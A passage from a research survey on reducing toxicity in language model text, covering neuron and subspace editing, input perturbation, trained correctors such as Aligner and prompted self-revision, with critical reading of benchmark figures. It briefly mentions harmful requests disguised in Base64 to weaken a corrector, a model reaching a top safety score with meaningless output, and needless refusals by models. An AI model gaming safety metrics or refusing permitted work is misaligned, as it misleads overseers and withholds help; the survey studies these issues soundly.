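| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.22 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 43.44 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 25.21 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | not tested |
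| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | not tested |

These figures come from versions of Perspective that Jigsaw has since changed, and they don't all come from the same version. Lu and colleagues queried the service between January and May 2022 but copied every earlier result except PPO's from the 2021 study. The table still matters because Welleck and colleagues compared their corrector with its results, and the corrector's toxicity probability was slightly lower than Quark's.

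The main perplexity column is misleading because it probably mixes two scales. It gives 11.31 for unmodified GPT-2, which is nearly tripled by DAPT, but Liu and colleagues had measured 25.45 for the same unmodified model. Relative to 25.45, DAPT raised perplexity by 23% and DExperts by 27%. Relative to 11.31, PPO raised it by 26% and Quark by 10%. If the scales do differ, DExperts raised perplexity about as much as PPO, and only Quark raised it clearly less.

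Differences in toxicity were much smaller in human ratings than in Perspective scores. People who compared pairs of continuations for Lu and colleagues rated Quark's as less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. Quark tied with both DAPT and PPO, at 12% each way, although DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times as high as Quark's. On a separate set of story-writing prompts, the judges favored Quark over both.

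The rarity of toxic continuations partly explains this apparent contradiction. If all prompts are equally risky, toxicity probabilities of 0.360 and 0.035 over 25 continuations mean that about 1.8% and 0.14% of single continuations are toxic. Most pairs would then contain nothing toxic, so the judges would see little difference in toxicity. The advantage may be real, but a reader who sees one continuation at a time would rarely notice it.

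Even the ranking of these methods depends on the test. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran several of them on GPT-2 Large with a newer version of Perspective. They used 1,199 of the hardest prompts, three continuations per prompt and a temperature of 0.1, at which the model almost always picks the most likely token. The average maximum toxicity was 0.591 with no intervention, 0.527 with DExperts and 0.297 with GeDi. GeDi now did far better than DExperts, possibly because DExperts only chooses among tokens that are already likely under the main model, and there may be very few of those at such a low temperature.

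### Turning down the neurons that respond to toxicity

Much of the work since 2024 has involved finding and weakening the parts of a model that contribute to toxic text. In *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), Apple researchers introduced AurA, which does this for single neurons. A neuron here is a unit in a layer of the model that produces one number for each token the model reads.

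Suau and colleagues treat every neuron as a possible toxicity detector. They run 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments through the model and record each neuron's highest value for each comment. Then they calculate each neuron's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The AUROC is about 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to toxicity and 1 for a perfect detector.

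AurA leaves neurons at or below 0.5 unchanged. It multiplies the output of every other neuron m by

αₘ = 1 − 2 × (AUROCₘ − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its output, one with 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector keeps none. A neuron's output before the layer's final step is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Multiplying those weights and the constant by αₘ therefore has the same effect as scaling the output by αₘ every time the model runs. Developers can make the change once and then run the model as usual, with no retraining and no extra computation per token.

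The gradual scale matters because the model also needs many of these neurons for ordinary text. When Suau and colleagues silenced every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 in MPT-7B, perplexity rose from about 6 to over 1,000. Turning all of these neurons down by the same factor was just as destructive. Turning down randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the AUROC picks out relevant neurons.

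On 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, AurA lowered Mistral 7B's overall toxicity from 0.380 to 0.173. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.24 to 6.96, and accuracy on five common-sense tests stayed the same. On Llama 2 7B, toxicity fell from 0.379 to 0.218, but perplexity rose more, from 5.98 to 7.96. The researchers scored the texts with an open classifier instead of Perspective, partly because they thought Google might discontinue Perspective. Human raters also found AurA's continuations about half as toxic as the original models'.

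On Mistral, completely silencing a carefully chosen number of the strongest detectors worked better than AurA, bringing toxicity down to 0.103 with a slightly smaller rise in perplexity. However, this method requires a search for the right number on each model. On Llama 2 it also reduced common-sense accuracy by four percentage points, whereas AurA reduced it by almost nothing.

The method also depends on the examples used to find the neurons. It failed to counter some instructions that told an instruction-following model to be unethical or foolish. Suau and colleagues suggest that the toxic comments they used as examples did not cover those ideas.

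### Removing a toxic subspace

Duan and colleagues argue that looking for individual toxic parts is the wrong approach. A feed-forward layer in a language model adds up many fixed vectors, giving each a weight that depends on the text. Even without the vectors most closely linked to toxic words, the others can still add up to the same direction. When they removed the 500 most toxic vectors, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model.

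Their method, GLOSS, removes whole directions. It starts with 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and finds the main directions in which each layer's outputs differ between the two. For each direction it lists the most closely associated words and counts how many appear on a list of bad words. It keeps the directions with high counts from all layers and condenses them into a small set of perpendicular unit vectors v₁ … vᵣ. These span the "toxic subspace". Finally, it edits the weight matrix W that produces each selected layer's output:

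W_clean = (I − Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ) × W

The matrix in brackets subtracts the part of an output that lies in the toxic subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. If the subspace were a single direction, and an output had a component of 3 along it and a component of 4 perpendicular to it, only the component of 4 would remain.

On the hardest RealToxicityPrompts, GLOSS lowered the Detoxify score of Qwen3 8B from 0.452 to 0.253, while perplexity rose from 10.60 to 11.38. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave a score of 0.462, so the choice of directions matters. But GLOSS chooses the directions using a list of bad words, and the test scored only the first ten tokens of each continuation, so the results are weak evidence about whether it reduces hostility expressed in polite words.

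Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, chose directions in the hidden state by their effect on the model's output. They had the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, then removed each word of the continuations in turn to find the words that raised the toxicity score. For those words, they calculated which changes to the final hidden state would most affect the model's probability of writing them. They combined the main directions into a subspace and, each time the model wrote a token, subtracted part of the hidden state's component in that subspace.

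Mistral 7B's average Detoxify score on the hard prompts fell from 50.4% to 31.4%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 9.19. Applying the change only when a classifier predicted toxicity gave better results on both measures, with a score of 28.6% and a perplexity of 8.58. GPT-2 Medium's score barely changed, from 54.3% to 53.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size, but an earlier subspace method in their comparison reduced the same model's score to 24.5%, so size can't be the whole explanation.

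One of their examples shows that a small change in wording can be enough to get a good score. The prompt said that a television host is "full of", which the original model completed with a swear word and the edited model with "it". The edited version has a toxicity score close to zero, although the insult is still recognizable.

### Attention heads and input embeddings

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention heads, the units that pass information from one position in the text to another. They looked for heads that are necessary and sufficient for toxic output, meaning that the output would be toxic with the head's toxic signal and harmless without it. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so they estimated a score from recorded activations, under assumptions about what else influences the heads. As the model generates text, their method shifts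 the selected heads' outputs by the average difference between non-toxic and toxic examples.

On prompts derived from ToxiGen, the average Detoxify score of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.250 to 0.183, with almost no change in perplexity. The usual method, which chooses attention heads by how accurately each one predicts toxicity, gave a score of 0.208 and a much higher perplexity. In a human evaluation, average toxicity also fell, from 0.240 to 0.184, but the evaluation covered only 60 texts per method, so the difference amounts to three or four texts.

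Wang and colleagues also show that steering too strongly can reduce toxicity but badly damage the writing. On another set of prompts, shifting 72 heads with double the usual strength cut Llama's toxicity score to 0.011. However, perplexity more than doubled, and a language model that rated fluency from 0 to 2 gave the texts an average of 0.45.

Saglam and Kalogerias leave the whole model untouched and change its input. Their method, TIDE, alters the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for its tokens. The software adds small random changes U₁ … U_N to the embeddings X, lets the model continue each version, and measures how the toxicity score Φ responds:

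g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Here μ is the size of the random changes. The average g estimates the direction in which toxicity rises fastest, so the software moves the embeddings the opposite way and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the altered embeddings still correspond to the same words.

In the GPT-2 Large test described above, TIDE lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.156, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 63.9% to 0.3%. The second result is nearly guaranteed, because TIDE keeps working until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and Perspective is also used to grade the final text. Saglam and Kalogerias also graded the texts with Detoxify and still found that TIDE did better than rival methods at similar perplexity. TIDE is slow, taking up to about nine seconds where a competing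 method took one.

The results from 2026 look like this side by side:

| Study | Model | Prompts | Classifier | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, base | 1,199 hardest | Detoxify | 0.452 to 0.253 | 10.60 to 11.38 |
| Singh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | hardest set | Detoxify | 0.504 to 0.314 | 7.71 to 9.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | derived from ToxiGen | Detoxify | 0.250 to 0.183 | 13.01 to 13.02 |
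| Saglam and Kalogerias | GPT-2 Large | 1,199 hardest | Perspective | 0.591 to 0.156 | 4.13 to 5.53 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their toxicity and perplexity figures were calculated differently. The first three rows give average toxicity scores, but the last gives the average of the highest of three scores. Singh and colleagues calculated perplexity on existing text, and Saglam and Kalogerias calculated it on the model's own continuations.

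All four methods need the model's weights, hidden states or embeddings, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide. DExperts is a partial exception, because it can work with only a list of the most likely tokens. A corrector needs only the finished text, so it can work with a model whose internals are hidden.

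## Training a separate model to correct the text

Welleck and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and treat its continuation as a draft for the corrector to rewrite. If x is the prompt, y₀ the draft and y the corrected text, the probability of ending up with y is

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) × p_θ(y | y₀, x)

Here p₀ is the generator, p_θ is the corrector, and the sum runs over every draft the generator could write. Suppose the generator can write only two drafts, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the corrector turns them into a particular sentence with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. The probability of getting that sentence is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. Real generators can write far too many drafts to compute this sum, so the software samples one draft and then one correction of it. It can also run the corrector repeatedly, each time on the previous correction.

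### Making training examples from scored samples

Welleck and colleagues had no human-edited drafts to train a corrector on, so they made their own examples from the models' output. They call this procedure self-corrective learning.

The software samples several continuations of each training prompt, scores them and adds them to a pool. It then pairs continuations of the same prompt that have different scores, using the worse one as the draft and the better one as the target. Ten continuations with ten different scores give 45 training pairs.

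Welleck and colleagues define a value v(y) that the corrector should raise, and for this task they describe it as the Perspective score, which measures toxicity. Taken literally, this definition would train the corrector to make texts more toxic. Since better texts here are less toxic ones, the value has to be something like 1 minus the toxicity score, so that a draft scoring 0.8 for toxicity has a value of 0.2.

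The corrector learns from the pairs by ordinary next-token training. For a draft y and a target y′, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

L = −log p_θ(y′ | y, x)

This loss falls as the corrector gives the target a higher probability. After a set number of updates, the corrector rewrites texts from the pool. The software scores the new versions, adds them to the pool, forms new pairs and resumes training.

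The paper calls this last step exploration. Without it, no target could be better than the best text the generator produced. Exploration also adds the corrector's own texts to the pool, where they can serve as drafts for later pairs. This gives the corrector some training in improving text it has already corrected once.

### Choosing which pairs to learn from

The least toxic continuation in the pool may have nothing to do with the draft. If the corrector learned only from the biggest improvements, it might learn to ignore the draft and write something bland. Welleck and colleagues therefore favor targets that are both less toxic than the draft and similar to it. For a given draft y, the software picks the target y′ with probability

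P(y′ | y) = exp(α × (v(y′) − v(y)) + β × s(y, y′)) / Z(y)

The number s(y, y′) measures how similar the two texts are, α sets the weight of the improvement, and β sets the weight of the similarity. Z(y), the sum of the same exponential over all available targets for that draft, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a draft has a toxicity score of 0.8 and the pool contains two less toxic texts. Candidate A has a toxicity score of 0.1 but a similarity to the draft of only 0.3. Candidate B has a toxicity score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.9.

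| | Improvement | Similarity | Exponent with α = 1, β = 1 | Exponent with α = 5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Candidate B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

With equal weights, B's exponent is larger by 0.4, so the software picks B about 1.5 (e⁰·⁴) times as often as A, or 60% of the time. With α = 5, A's exponent is larger by 0.4, so the software picks A 60% of the time. A is ahead by 0.2 on improvement and behind by 0.6 on similarity, so the two candidates are equally likely when α is three times β.

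The absolute size of the weights matters too. With α = β = 10, the gap between the exponents grows from 0.4 to 4, and the software picks B 98% of the time. Welleck and colleagues do not report the weights they used for toxicity, so it's hard to know how strongly training pushed their corrector to preserve the draft.

Dividing by Z(y) gives every draft the same total weight, however small the possible improvement. A harmless draft with a toxicity score of 0.06 can therefore be paired with a text scoring 0.05, and the corrector will learn to replace the first with the second. Because every target must score better than its draft, the training data has no examples in which the draft should be left unchanged.

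### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

For the toxicity experiment, Welleck and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the generator and trained another copy of it as the corrector on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They tested the corrector on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts used to test the older methods, allowing up to three corrections per continuation.

Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.171 and toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.026. Perplexity rose only from 11.31 to 11.81. The continuations became slightly less varied, with distinct-2 falling from 0.85 to 0.80. Repeated corrections reduced toxicity further.

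These were the best toxicity results in the paper's comparison, but they were only slightly better than Quark's. About 260 of the 10,000 prompts produced a toxic continuation with the corrector, compared with 350 with Quark. Welleck and colleagues took Quark's result from an earlier paper, so a change in Perspective could account for some or all of the difference. At rates this low, Perspective's false positives could also matter.

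Copying old results into a new table can make comparisons misleading. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 and a toxicity probability of 0.254 for unmodified GPT-2 Large. The older papers put that probability at 0.520, but the table repeats their figures for DAPT, PPO and Quark. As a result, DAPT, which is further training on non-toxic text, appears to make GPT-2 more toxic, with a toxicity probability of 0.360. The table also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts without a corrector. DPO has the same toxicity probability as the corrector, 0.026, though its perplexity is 21.59.

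Welleck and colleagues collected no human ratings of toxicity. They asked people to judge fluency, but only for restaurant descriptions, which were part of a different task. The lack of toxicity ratings matters because Quark's large advantage over DAPT in Perspective scores had disappeared in human ratings. Using Perspective for both training and grading may also have made the corrector look better than it was.

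One of the paper's examples suggests that the corrector can change a text far more than it needs to. The prompt is "Waters then went on to call the Trump", and the draft continues by calling the administration a "bunch of idiots". The corrected version has Waters dismissing the administration's support for a trade agreement as "a total non-event". This removes the insult but also gives Waters a different opinion on a different subject, when a milder insult would have stayed much closer to the draft.

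### Correcting larger models

Welleck and colleagues trained the corrector on GPT-2 Large's output and also applied it to three other generators. They don't name the measure they used for this test, but the results match their toxicity probabilities.

| Generator | Without corrector | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.383 | 0.027 |
| GPT-3 | 0.182 | 0.025 |
| GPT-3 Instruct | 0.275 | 0.023 |

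The method's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need access to the weights of the model whose text it corrects. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and its weights were never public, so outside researchers could not retrain it with PPO or Quark. A corrector with 774 million parameters still made its output less toxic.

Toxicity after correction was almost the same for all three generators and for GPT-2 Large, which suggests that it depends mainly on the corrector. The corrector also rewrote every continuation, including the harmless ones, so a user who asked for GPT-3's writing would have received text that GPT-2 Large had revised. The transfer results cover only toxicity, not fluency, so it's unclear how much of GPT-3's better writing the corrector preserved.

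Correction also takes extra time. With up to three corrections, each text can need four rounds of generation instead of one. On another task in the paper, also with up to three corrections, the average time per sentence rose from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

The same computation could produce four continuations, and a developer could keep the least toxic one. If each had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, all four would be toxic less than once in a million times. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real prompts differ in risk. Still, this is an obvious alternative, and Welleck and colleagues did not test it for toxicity. One advantage of the corrector is that it can work without a toxicity classifier once trained, while choosing the least toxic continuation requires a classifier every time.

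### Which parts of the training matter

Welleck and colleagues removed parts of the training procedure to see how much each contributed, but only on two tasks other than toxicity reduction. In one, a model solves arithmetic word problems by writing short programs. In the other, CommonGen, it must write a sentence containing a given set of words.

| Training | Arithmetic problems solved | Required words included |
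|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.24% | 94.55% |
| All pairs equally likely | 77.25% | 93.49% |
| Target need not be better than draft | 62.35% | 91.76% |
| No exploration | 73.49% | not tested |

Pairing worse texts with better ones clearly mattered most. Exploration also helped, and on a harder set of school mathematics problems it raised the success rate from 17.60% to 23.96%. The sampling rule changed results by only about one percentage point on either task.

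Changing the weights could make much more difference for toxicity than it did in the arithmetic experiment. There, a program is either correct or incorrect, so its value is 1 or 0 and every improving pair has an improvement of exactly 1. The factor exp(α) is then the same for every candidate and cancels out, so the experiment tested only the similarity part of the rule. Toxicity scores vary continuously, so both parts affect which targets the corrector learns from.

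### Aligner learns from revised answers

Many later methods also train a separate corrector, but on different examples. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to improve chatbots' answers to questions. They collected answers to 27,000 questions from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators revise them to be more helpful, harmless and honest. Answers that already met these standards stayed unchanged. Unlike the corrector of Welleck and colleagues, which learns from texts that happened to score better, Aligner learns from deliberate revisions.

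Before training Aligner on the revisions, Ji and colleagues trained it on examples in which the correct output was an exact copy of the original answer. This warm-up improved Aligner's final performance. It also supplied the kind of example missing from self-corrective learning, teaching Aligner that it can leave a good answer unchanged.

Ji and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for training on pairs, and it applies to both methods. The chance of reaching a revised answer y′ by way of any draft is at least the chance of reaching it by way of the one draft y in the training data:

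p(y′ | x) ≥ p₀(y | x) × p_θ(y′ | y, x)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−log p(y′ | x) ≤ −log p₀(y | x) − log p_θ(y′ | y, x)

The left side is the combined loss of the two models, which the method aims to reduce. The generator's term on the right is fixed because the generator does not change. Training the corrector lowers the other term, and so lowers an upper bound on the combined loss. This does not require access to the generator's weights or even its probabilities.

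The resources needed to train Aligner do not depend on the size of the generator. Ji and colleagues estimate that for a model with 70 billion parameters, DPO needs 11.25 times the training resources of the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and reinforcement learning from human feedback needs 22.5 times. These ratios are based on the number of parameters each method trains, so they only roughly reflect the actual resources needed.

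The researchers applied the same three correctors to 11 generators. The figures below are for the middle-sized Aligner on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of questions about harmful topics. Each figure is a percentage improvement, calculated by comparing corrected answers with the originals, so it does not show what share of answers remained harmful.

| Generator | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA |
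|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 47.0% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude 2 | 30.3% | 42.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | 25.8% | 28.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2.4% | 4.1% | −6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 16.1% |

Aligner helped most when the generator had little safety training, as with Alpaca. Llama 2 70B Chat already gave mostly safe answers, and correction made them slightly less helpful on HarmfulQA. A larger corrector was only a little better: average harmlessness gains on BeaverTails were 19.7% with 2 billion parameters and 24.5% with 13 billion.

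Ji and colleagues also found a direction in Aligner's internal activations that corresponds to correcting. Scaling it up or down while the model was writing changed the amount of editing almost in proportion, from near-exact copying to extensive revision. In principle, a developer could use this to adjust the amount of editing after training. In self-corrective learning, by contrast, α and β affect the amount of editing only through the choice of training examples.

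### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only once it is complete, so a bad opening can affect everything the generator writes after it. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence before the generator writes the next one. The corrector copies or rewrites the sentence, the software adds the result to the answer so far, and the generator continues from the corrected text. If the corrector replaces an insult in the opening sentence, the insult is no longer in the generator's input when it writes the rest.

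Lou and colleagues used a corrector with 2 billion parameters to improve the harmlessness of Llama 2 70B Chat by up to 36.0% and its helpfulness by up to 41.2%, as judged by GPT-4. Aligner's much smaller gains on the same generator suggest that correcting early helps, though the two papers used different training data and test samples. After many rounds of correction, the answers became too long and their helpfulness declined, while their harmlessness kept rising.

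This method also requires slightly more of the generator than Aligner does, since Aligner needs only the finished answer. Here the generator must be able to continue a partly written answer that another model has edited.

Some researchers have applied correctors to the plans of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a corrector based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads the agent's written reasoning before each action. It leaves safe reasoning alone, redirects reasoning that would lead to a forbidden action, and revises needless refusals so that the agent resumes its task. The agent then chooses its action based on the corrected reasoning. The corrections in the training data change only what is needed to fix the problem, a stricter version of the similarity goal in self-corrective learning.

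### Keeping the meaning

The Waters example shows why similarity matters, and several later projects train for it more directly. *Text Detoxification* (2025) is about rewriting toxic text while keeping the author's position. An earlier system, DetoxLLM, removed toxicity well but kept little of the original meaning. The newer method uses reinforcement learning with rewards for both detoxification and similarity of meaning, so the reward falls if the corrector removes toxicity by changing the subject.

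Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, set an even stricter rule for text that is already safe. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to rewrite passages of web text, using separate rewards for safe and unsafe originals. If the original was safe, the corrector earned 1 for copying it exactly and 0 for changing anything. If it was unsafe, the reward was

R = ½ × (quality + safety)

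where another model judged both the quality and the safety of the new version. By the end of training, the corrector's versions of safe passages overlapped with the originals by about 98%, and its versions of unsafe passages by about 63%. It had learned to edit mainly where there was something to fix, which the pairing rule of Welleck and colleagues does not teach.

### Using corrections as training data

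Tan and colleagues at Meta used their corrector to prepare training data for another model. They left the beginning of each unsafe document unchanged and had the corrector rewrite the next 128 tokens. A model trained on these examples learns to continue an unsafe opening safely, whereas filtered data may contain no such openings. The corrector does not run when people use the model, so it adds no delay.

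A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained from scratch on the rewritten text averaged 96.7 across several safety tests, including RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 85.2 for the same model trained on the original text. Training on the rewrites hardly improved the quality of the model's writing. Continuing to train an existing model on the rewrites raised its safety score from 76.9 to 86.5.

The paper's best continued-training result, 91.1, did not use the corrector. The model wrote 16 continuations of each passage, and a judge compared them with the original text to find good and bad examples for DPO. Adding the corrector's versions to the comparison lowered the score to 88.9. On RealToxicityPrompts, the method without the corrector raised the share of safe outputs from 88.1% to 96.0%. GPT-OSS-120B judged safety in this test, so the figures are not comparable with Perspective scores. A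 different model judged safety during training, which makes the test more independent than one that uses the same classifier for both training and evaluation.

A model can get a high safety score without writing usable text. In one failed experiment, a model trained on single continuations it had written itself, with no judge to reject bad ones, ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score was 99.5, the highest in the comparison.

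### How well trained correctors do in other tests

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, compared Aligner with two other trained correctors. Ethical-aligner came from an earlier project. Granite-aligner was a 2-billion-parameter model that the researchers, who work at IBM, had trained themselves. They gave three base models 313 requests for harmful material and rated the answers from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible).

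| Generator | No corrector | Aligner | ethical-aligner | granite-aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.055 | 0.098 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.390 | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.142 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.212 |

All three correctors made the answers much safer, and Aligner did best on two of the three generators. Aligner worked less well when the researchers disguised the requests with Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. On Llama 3, it then reduced the harm score only from 0.171 to 0.129. Granite-aligner did not change that score.

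In another test, language models compared the original and corrected answers and preferred granite-aligner's corrections, with average win rates between 98.5% and 99.6%. Yet in the table, granite-aligner left the most harm in the answers. The results probably differ because granite-aligner changes only answers it classifies as harmful, and on BeaverTails it detected just 67% of the harmful ones. If the win rates cover only the answers it changed, they don't account for the harmful ones it missed.

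Aligner more often makes the opposite mistake, changing answers that were harmless. Azmat and colleagues counted an answer as flagged when Aligner's version shared too few words with the original. On a set of answers to XSTest, a test for excessive caution, only about half of the flagged answers were harmful. Ethical-aligner rewrote nearly everything. Most text in ordinary conversations is harmless, so a corrector used on them could make far more unnecessary changes than useful ones.

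In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to make corrections more specific and much faster. They trained six correctors, one each for profanity, social bias, violence, sexual content, unethical behavior and general harm. A small classifier, called a router, either chooses one corrector for each answer or leaves the answer alone.

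The router and the correctors are all adapters, small additions to the generator's own weights. For a weight matrix W₀, an adapter learns two narrow matrices A and B, and the model uses

W = W₀ + AB

A and B together usually have less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. These adapters take effect only after a marker at the end of the answer, so the model can reuse the calculations it has already made for the conversation, whereas a separate corrector would have to read everything again. In a test with five-turn conversations, the delay before the first corrected word stayed constant as the conversation grew.

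The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines how many harmful answers it finds with how often its detections are correct. The researchers took the correct labels from another classifier, Granite Guardian, so this score partly measures agreement between two automated systems. The design also requires access to the generator's weights, which Welleck and colleagues' method did not need. It corrects only one kind of harm per answer, so an answer that is both obscene and threatening would be corrected for only one of the two.

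### Whether a corrector needs special training

An ordinary instruction-following model can also correct text when prompted to. When Azmat and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct this way, its corrections beat the original answers more often than Aligner's did on all six of their test sets. On BeaverTails, Llama's average win rate was 98.5% and Aligner's was 95.0%. But the judges often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences in win rate don't mean much. With another group of judges, Llama had the higher win rate on five of the six sets.

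Campbell and colleagues similarly found that Granite models given only a prompt corrected harmful answers about as well as the adapters trained for the job. Both comparisons used models from 2024 or later, which had already learned to follow instructions. GPT-2 Large had no such training, so a prompt would have been a poor substitute for the corrector that Welleck and colleagues trained in 2022.

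There are still reasons to train a separate corrector. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to rewrite unsafe passages until they trained it for the task. A trained corrector can also be smaller and faster. Granite-aligner took about 11 to 14 seconds to process 16 answers, while the prompted Llama model, which has four times as many parameters, took 18 to 24.

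## Prompting a language model to revise its own text

A model that follows instructions can write a continuation and then revise it in response to a critique. The method does not change the model's weights, so it also works with models that companies offer only as a paid service. The critique can come from a toxicity classifier, another model or the model itself. Researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction when the model has only its own judgement and a general instruction to guide the revision.

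### CRITIC: feedback from Perspective

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had OpenAI's models revise their own continuations with feedback from Perspective. If x is the prompt, yᵢ the current text and cᵢ the critique, the model samples the next version from

yᵢ₊₁ ~ P(· | examples, x, yᵢ, cᵢ)

The examples are a few worked corrections for the model to follow. The model receives the prompt, the draft and a critique, whereas the corrector that Welleck and colleagues trained receives only the prompt and the draft.

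To produce the critique, the software sends the text to Perspective, which returns an overall toxicity score and scores for six attributes. The software picks the attribute with the highest score and puts its name and score into a fixed sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model then rewrites the text. The process stops when the overall score falls below 0.1, or after four rounds.

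Gou and colleagues tested this on 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. In a second version, the model estimated the toxicity scores itself instead of getting them from Perspective.

| Model | Source of the scores | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-003 | no correction | 0.344 | 0.210 | 13.97 |
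| Text-Davinci-003 | Perspective | 0.180 | 0.045 | 14.43 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | the model itself | 0.353 | 0.227 | 15.16 |
| ChatGPT | no correction | 0.325 | 0.192 | 14.54 |
| ChatGPT | Perspective | 0.173 | 0.040 | 15.66 |
| ChatGPT | the model itself | 0.339 | 0.223 | 17.33 |

When ChatGPT revised its text using Perspective's scores, its toxicity probability fell by about four fifths. When the models used their own scores instead, the probability rose slightly for both ChatGPT and Text-Davinci-003. These rises may be due to chance, but there is no sign that self-scoring reduced toxicity.

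Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is vital and that models struggle to reduce toxicity on their own. The first claim is hard to judge because Perspective scores determined when revision stopped and also measured the final text's toxicity, as they did for TIDE. Generating fresh continuations until one scored below 0.1 would have improved the result even without a critique. Gou and colleagues checked for this effect only in question answering, where answers revised with critiques beat the best of several fresh answers by 4.5 and 3.3 percentage points on the two models.

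Removing Perspective also changed two things at once, because the model then had to both critique its text and decide when to stop. If it gave an insult a toxicity score of 5%, revision would presumably have stopped with the insult still in the text. The model may therefore have failed to detect toxicity rather than failed to remove it.

### Seven rounds without outside feedback

*On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (Krishna, 2023) reports much better results from a model's own judgement. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The first instruction already asked for a non-toxic completion. In each of seven further steps, the model had to evaluate the toxicity of its last sentence and write a less toxic one. Perspective scored the results, but the model received no feedback from it.

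Most of the improvement came early. After one step, the average toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 at a temperature of 0.1, and from 0.27 to 0.17 at the more random setting of 0.8. Krishna stopped at seven steps because each one made the conversation longer, and it would have become too long for the model.

The first step lowered the score of about 70% of the texts and raised it for about 10%. In later steps a larger share of scores rose, though more still fell than rose. Krishna calls this "self-doubt" and describes it as the model turning an acceptable answer into a toxic one. However, the count includes every increase, even one from 0.05 to 0.06, so it shows that another step can make a text worse, but not how often an acceptable text's score rose above 0.5.

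In one example, the score started above 0.8 and was still above 0.7 after seven steps. The prompt contained a swear word, and the model was instructed to repeat the prompt in its answer. The words the model added were polite from the start. If Perspective scored the whole answer, the model could not have removed the swear word without disobeying. Yet in another example, the model also repeated an equally crude prompt, and the score fell from above 0.8 to 0.1 in one step. It is unclear which part of the answers Perspective scored, so the high score in the first example may be weak evidence of how well the model can correct itself.

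Krishna's result doesn't necessarily contradict CRITIC's. Krishna told the model to write something less toxic at every step, whether or not it had found a problem. In CRITIC, the model's own scores determined what it was told about the text and when it could stop. A model may be able to write more politely on request without being good at recognizing toxic text.

### Does the model recognize the problem?

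Research on "moral self-correction" tests this possibility more directly. The term comes from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), in which the AI company Anthropic studied stereotypes and discrimination rather than toxicity. The study used models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on human feedback. Some questions could be answered with a stereotyped guess, but the correct answer was that there was not enough information to tell. Asking the largest model to avoid bias, and to reason about how to do so before answering, reduced its bias score by 84%.

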